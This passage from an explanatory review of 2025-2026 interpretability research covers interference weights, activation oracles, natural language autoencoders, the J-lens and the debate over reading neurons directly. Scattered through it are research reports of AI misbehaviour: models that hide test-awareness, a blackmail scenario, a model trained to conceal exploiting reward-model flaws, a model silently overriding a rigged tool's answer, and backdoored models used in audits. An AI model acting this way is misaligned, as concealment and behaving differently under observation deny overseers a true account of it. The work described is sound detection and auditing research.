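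Such tests have become easier to run. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic released *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library of tools for finding, displaying and checking circuits.

Reading the graphs is still slow, partly because the features are often too specific. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. This is one reason researchers group features by hand. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an attempt to automate the grouping with the open library. Its author had first spent several days annotating activations by hand. The method takes features from a graph, runs related prompts that keep the concepts but change the context, and infers each feature's role from the differences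 in activation.

### Connections that the model would be better off without

Better graphs would still explain one prompt at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that the team had studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. They now suspected these weights were the main obstacle to a general account of a model.

Olah and colleagues first studied the problem in toy models, where they knew which connections should exist. When they trained the same model from two random starts, the real connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues thought safety researchers could probably ignore interference weights, but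 weren't fully convinced.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, which came to about 331 million weights.

Their main example was the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model gets the right answer because its other paths lower the score of "utions", and "E" is the only token to which they all give a fairly high score.

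The researchers measured two properties of each weight. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse, and is cheaper to calculate:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores, and Varₚ is their variance, with each token counted according to its predicted probability. A weight that adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000002. A weight that adds only 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of about 0.026, which is about 13,000 times as large.

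A weight's size alone was an unreliable guide. A feature for Chinese text had sensible large weights, toward the opening bytes of Chinese characters, but a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights toward Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, though those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

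The researchers could remove the least effective 70% of the weights while raising the loss by only 0.01 nats, and 85% while raising it by less than 0.1. That still left tens of millions of weights for a model with one layer. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were at least slightly helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only about 2.4% of the weights, but that is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Finding them would also require calculating the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even for a model this small.

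Turner, Wu and Batson concluded that a better way of scoring weights wouldn't be enough and that the features themselves were probably the wrong units. An outside project, *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, instead trains the transcoder to use few connections. The resulting features and connections are often readable, but the dictionary sometimes splits the direction that matters for the computation into several features, so the method misses it.

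The connections can be useful even without a complete diagram. In Anthropic's May 2026 notes, Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that features' connections to later parts of the model help predict which features will change the model's behavior. In 2024, features' labels had not reliably predicted this.

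## 2025 to 2026: Turning a model's activations into words

An attribution graph can show how a model reaches an answer, but it is slow to read and often doesn't explain the answer. Many safety questions are simpler. A researcher may only want to know what a model represents at a certain token, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. In 2025 and 2026, the team and its collaborators developed several ways to describe these representations in words without tracing the computation.

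### Asking about activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) tested whether models can report on their own activations. Nobody can tell a true report from an invented one in ordinary conversation, so Lindsey added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but even the strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

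*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete concepts instead of the correct one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found no false alarms when nothing had been added. Models therefore seem more reliable at reporting that something is unusual than at identifying what it is.

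In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model uses the same directions to represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An active "desperation" direction therefore doesn't show whose desperation the model is representing.

Another approach is to train a second model to read the activations. In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

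h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The training tasks were answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of the four kinds of test.

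These results are hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a confident but invented reason for a model's behavior, and rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10%. More fundamentally, researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know.

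### Training on a round trip

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, they compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a piece of English text. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. **The verbalizer** receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
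2. **The reconstructor** reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. It contains the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a linear step.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

As with the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the team reports the result as the share of variance explained.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as its input and the original activation as its target. The verbalizer has to choose words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. If it writes three descriptions of the same activation, with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the third less likely.

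This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style, and the variance explained rose to between 60 and 80%.

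To check whether the text also became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. Opus, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original prompt would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show progress during training but don't show that the method is better than others.

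The two copies could also have developed a private code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The team used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian.

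The model seemed to keep treating Russian as the user's real first language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. It is hard to see what question to an activation oracle would have led them to these examples.

The audit also looked for unvoiced suspicions of being tested. The researchers ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check whether any description showed awareness of a test. The check flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it flagged 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations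 on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team changed things that should affect that belief. The rate rose when the team steered the model toward awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it about the same. The rate is useful for comparing evaluations, but it isn't the probability that a model suspects a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did, because they covered only 50 random tokens, which usually missed the relevant passage.

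Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using the model from the 2025 case studies that exploits flaws in reward models. Its training had included fake documents about these flaws and had taught it to hide that it aimed to exploit them. An automated auditor had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting known flaws. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

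This is an improvement, but most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual flaws but not reward models. When auditors could search just the data that contained the fake documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it didn't help.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions often contain false statements about the prompt, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Such an error can even help the reconstructor, because the name of a Korean source indicates that the activations are about Korean history.

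Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but among false claims, removing those related to the topic worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Both effects were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens, so the team looks for repeated themes in the descriptions. These tests covered only claims about the prompt, because nobody has a list of true claims about the model's reasoning.

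Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about bad news could be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction score. In the Dallas example, by contrast, researchers tested what the Texas features did by swapping them for California features.

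In one such experiment, the team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that said even numbers were rewarded, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's activation, which made odd answers much more common. The edit changed only the word "rewarded", so it didn't simply insert the new answer. However, the model's behavior in this setup was sensitive to small details and didn't replicate on the public version.

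Šekrst and Geld reply that such an experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. Their more serious objection is that researchers can follow the advice to confirm every finding by another method when they study ordinary behavior, but they most lack an independent test for hidden goals and unspoken beliefs.

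Other studies also found a gap between identifying an activation and describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and its descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where the reconstruction depends on a phrase that is false.

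*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a project of Anthropic's Fellows Program, provides the clearest evidence on both sides. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to infer an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained real information that the model couldn't easily report.

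Bazzani and Mossing saw every score they tracked improve over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved math problems. Longer training also didn't help the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is the sort of causal claim that Šekrst and Geld doubt.

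The researchers made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a separate reward for true claims in the last 50 steps of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the prompt.

The method does work in some new settings. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

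### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a much cheaper method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix as if it came from the last layer. This works well in late layers. Earlier layers represent information along different directions, so the resulting words often make no sense. The J-lens corrects for this in three steps:

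1. Calculate the Jacobian that relates an activation at one layer and token to the final residual stream, at that token and at later ones.
2. Average these Jacobians over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply any activation h from that layer by J, then apply the model's usual output steps.

With U as the output matrix, the formula is

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J h))

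This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects that depend on a single context. Suppose that in three prompts, a small step along some direction changes the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2, and the score of "Tuesday" by 2, −2 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider" but not "Tuesday".

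The list can include words that the model never writes. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens ranked 21 highest at one layer, 42 at a later layer, and 49 only in the last layers, which matches the order of the calculation.

Each word also has its own direction, so researchers can swap two concepts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8 before the swap and 6 after it. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

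The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would show little about reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked only at earlier layers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

### Evidence for a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can represent the J-space. It typically combines about 25 directions and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To see whether this small part had a special role, they built directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each one in two:

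| Part of the concept that the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The part in the J-space (10 to 15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the effect on the answer came from the small part, and much of the rest seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers.

The researchers compared this with global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from.

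One experiment tested whether many computations read from the J-space. Replacing "France" with "China" there led the model to give China's capital, language and continent, with the same swap working for all three. Across 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps were most reliable for countries and did poorly for number words, so either the J-space is far from fully shared between computations, or the lens captures only part of the sharing.

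Another experiment looked for computations that bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Swapping the J-space's character count for a line changed the model's answer about the line's length but not where it broke the next line. The line-breaking computation that the team had studied in 2025 therefore appears to work outside the J-space.

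When researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell close to zero in the strongest version of the test.

In the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then called the situation a test 3% of the time instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. It still refused in most runs, so awareness of a test was only one reason for its good behavior.

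The theory also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with concepts it might put into words, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to reflect on ethical principles. In later tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22.

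These experiments support a functional claim, and the paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. A transformer lacks the feedback loops that global workspace theory describes in the brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. They discussed the work with Lindsey while writing their commentary, and some later experiments responded to their questions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes the more cautious view that the J-space is clearly significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace.

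### Limits of the lens, and the J++ lens

The lens may not work on every model. In *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one measure. The replication used fewer text sequences than the original study's roughly 1,000, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a workspace. They found the logit lens useful in practice, though less reliable in early layers. On the model with the hidden motive, the J-lens, but not the logit lens, showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of ordinary answers.

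In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's research notes. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, including some that add mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer and calculates a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly serve to discard the groups that give poor readings.

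It also filters out spurious words and uses a change from another variant, the R-lens. The R-lens treats some of the model's internal scaling factors as fixed when calculating the Jacobians. This leaves the activations unchanged and gives cleaner readings in early layers, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses. The resulting lens still has one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more computation. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

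### Compared with an attribution graph

The new tools have a narrower aim than attribution graphs, because they describe what a model represents and not how it computes those representations. They also use different units of analysis. A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation, and the J-lens uses one direction per word.

| | Attribution graph | Natural language autoencoder | J-lens |
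|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Features and their contributions to each other | A few paragraphs | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Traces a state to its causes | Yes, on one prompt | No | No |
| Preparation | Training a replacement for the MLP layers | Training two language models | Averaging Jacobians over 1,000 prompts |
| Cost of a reading | Often an hour or more of a researcher's time | About 500 generated tokens per activation | One matrix multiplication per layer |
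| Main weakness | Error terms and false shortcuts | Invented details | Concepts without a one-token name |

A natural language autoencoder can express relationships between concepts, and it may capture information that isn't stored along a single direction. But researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, or whether the verbalizer added a guess. Running it on every token also becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens takes little enough compute to use on every token, but it can't show how concepts are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

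A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how the methods differ. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. In a similar scenario, the J-lens listed "hiding" at the tool call and "secret" just after the wrong result. Only the attribution graph showed how each number influenced the answer. Features for "ends with 91", already active on the user's question, contributed more than the feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

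## 2026: The argument that neurons were readable after all

The team moved from neurons to directions in 2022 because it believed that superposition made most neurons unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in an informal essay that he and others had misread the classic evidence for this belief. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, and a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 became its example of superposition. His essay's main idea, which he presents as a working hypothesis, is that most neurons in modern networks are readable, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a dictionary.

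### Two explanations for a mixed neuron

Under superposition, a network could spread unrelated concepts across shared neurons in many ways that work about equally well, so researchers would learn almost nothing from finding that two concepts share a neuron. They would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

Cammarata thinks most mixed neurons have a different origin, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the finished neuron looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't followed its training.

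He also reinterprets the two examples from InceptionV1. In 2020, he and his co-authors looked for something that cats and the fronts of cars have in common and found nothing. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

The other example was the car feature that the network seemed to spread over several dog neurons. The 2020 paper assumed that later neurons would recover the car from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none of them reads it. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. This removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network, though the toy models of 2022 still show that networks can learn to overlap features.

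### Retraining InceptionV1

The original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with later improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He could then easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained network should have had the same problem, because it was the same size.

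He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable. In a small network, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. The superposition theory predicts that a smaller network will instead combine more unrelated concepts. When he retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons, he found that they were spreading into neighboring concepts.

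This is the strongest part of the essay, although it depends on Cammarata's own judgment of what is readable. Its implications for language models are also less clear. An image classifier has to distinguish a limited set of categories, while a language model stores a huge number of rare facts. Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure to share neurons to be greatest for such facts.

### One job per pole

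In 2023, neurons in language models did very poorly in Anthropic's ratings, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues now estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

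A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones toward zero. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if the up value is −2. With a gate of −3, the activation is within 0.3 of zero in both cases. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

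The two poles can therefore have different jobs, and a neuron with one clear job at each pole would count as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also assigned it some unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says the exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

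### Goodfire's three tests

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts.

First, they checked whether weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. After SoLU, the Anthropic team had worried that a neuron's weak activations might mean something different from its strong ones. That matters less if the model barely uses the weak ones, although a small average rise in loss could hide larger damage on rare kinds of text.

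Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do when they fire strongly. For each strong firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar cases into modes. A mode is defined by the neuron's role in a computation as well as by the text that activates it. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but others had several. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

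Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model that read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, so a description that got only the general topic right would often have been enough.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations from the description, token by token. Using these predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
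- **Writing new text.** The descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding. Bricken and colleagues wanted to run a similar test on dictionary features in 2023 but judged it too expensive. Goodfire's figure measures how much of the damage from removing a neuron is repaired. It doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once, because small errors could then build up.

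*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reported a less favorable result, using a model designed to keep only its most active neurons. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the model's neurons and used the descriptions to sort active from inactive examples, with an accuracy of 0.866. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 0.61 for the ordinary model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Goodfire's agents could run experiments on each neuron, so better descriptions may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

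### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one mixture-of-experts model. This was a favorable case, since Elhage and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, 17 of which were not mixture-of-experts models. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

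Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
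| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

By comparison, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Haiku 3.5 used 235 features per token, but it had a large reconstruction error, so the two numbers don't reflect the same standard of accuracy. Still, explaining a whole model in terms of neurons would require an extremely long account, even if every neuron had a clear description.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one expert untouched, which processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody had yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the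 token itself.

A single behavior can involve far fewer neurons. Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. They also traced the steps from city to state to capital, which Anthropic had studied with features in the Dallas example. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the agreement circuits were about as small and as accurate as circuits built from autoencoder features. This is the most direct comparison between neurons and features.

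### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, both published on November 23, 2026, also support the use of neurons. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap reconsidered three objections: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that models spread facts over many neurons.

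Most earlier studies described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what it adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to turn its output vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

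In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The J-lens also describes outputs using single tokens, so it could miss a second contribution that has no one-word name.

To address the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Anthropic's 2024 crosscoder study had found that many features changed direction considerably from layer to layer, so the result may depend on the model or on which parts of it researchers examine.

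The third objection turned out to be partly right. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This is more useful for explaining an answer than for finding a single place where a fact is stored.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

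*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

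Dictionary features had also performed worse than simple classifiers in 2025, and their defenders replied that a dictionary can be trained without labels. Using neurons requires neither labels nor a dictionary, which makes them a serious competitor for exploratory work.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. With separately trained dictionaries, researchers would first have to match features between the two models. They tested the neuron comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behavior) or broad misbehavior learned from narrow training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and the study suggests that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned earlier.

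Reading neurons as steering vectors still assumes that a direction has a stable meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. For both neurons and dictionaries, this means a label based on one strength may fail at another. However, Hewitt looked for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show that a model's own features or neurons behave this way.

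### Replies and interests

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

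Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the stream, which fits what Elhage and colleagues had observed in 2021.

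Goodfire has a commercial interest in the view that models are understandable, which is a good reason to give more weight to results from elsewhere, such as those of Arora and colleagues. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, according to the first article, so the Fellows' studies are less independent than they may seem.

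### Was dictionary learning a detour?

If most neurons are readable, researchers have a strong reason to prefer them to transcoders for studying MLP layers. Neurons and their connections are part of the model, although a description of a neuron can still be wrong. A transcoder reproduces a layer's output with some error, and it can produce the right output by a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Some of the computation that went into larger dictionaries might have been more useful for developing tools to read neurons.

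This doesn't mean the team chose badly in 2023. In blind ratings that year, raters found features far easier to interpret than neurons, and nobody yet had agents that could run experiments on thousands of neurons. The later studies also rely on techniques that matured during the years of dictionary learning, including circuit tracing and automated descriptions. But the J-lens needs no dictionary, so not all of these tools required dictionary learning to come first.

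Neurons also can't replace dictionaries for explaining attention. Attention heads read from the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of many neurons and heads, so the team needed features of the stream itself to explain why a head attended to "Aunt Sally". If Linsefors is right, superposition is also most likely to remain in the stream. The case for replacing dictionaries is therefore much stronger in MLP layers than in the residual stream.

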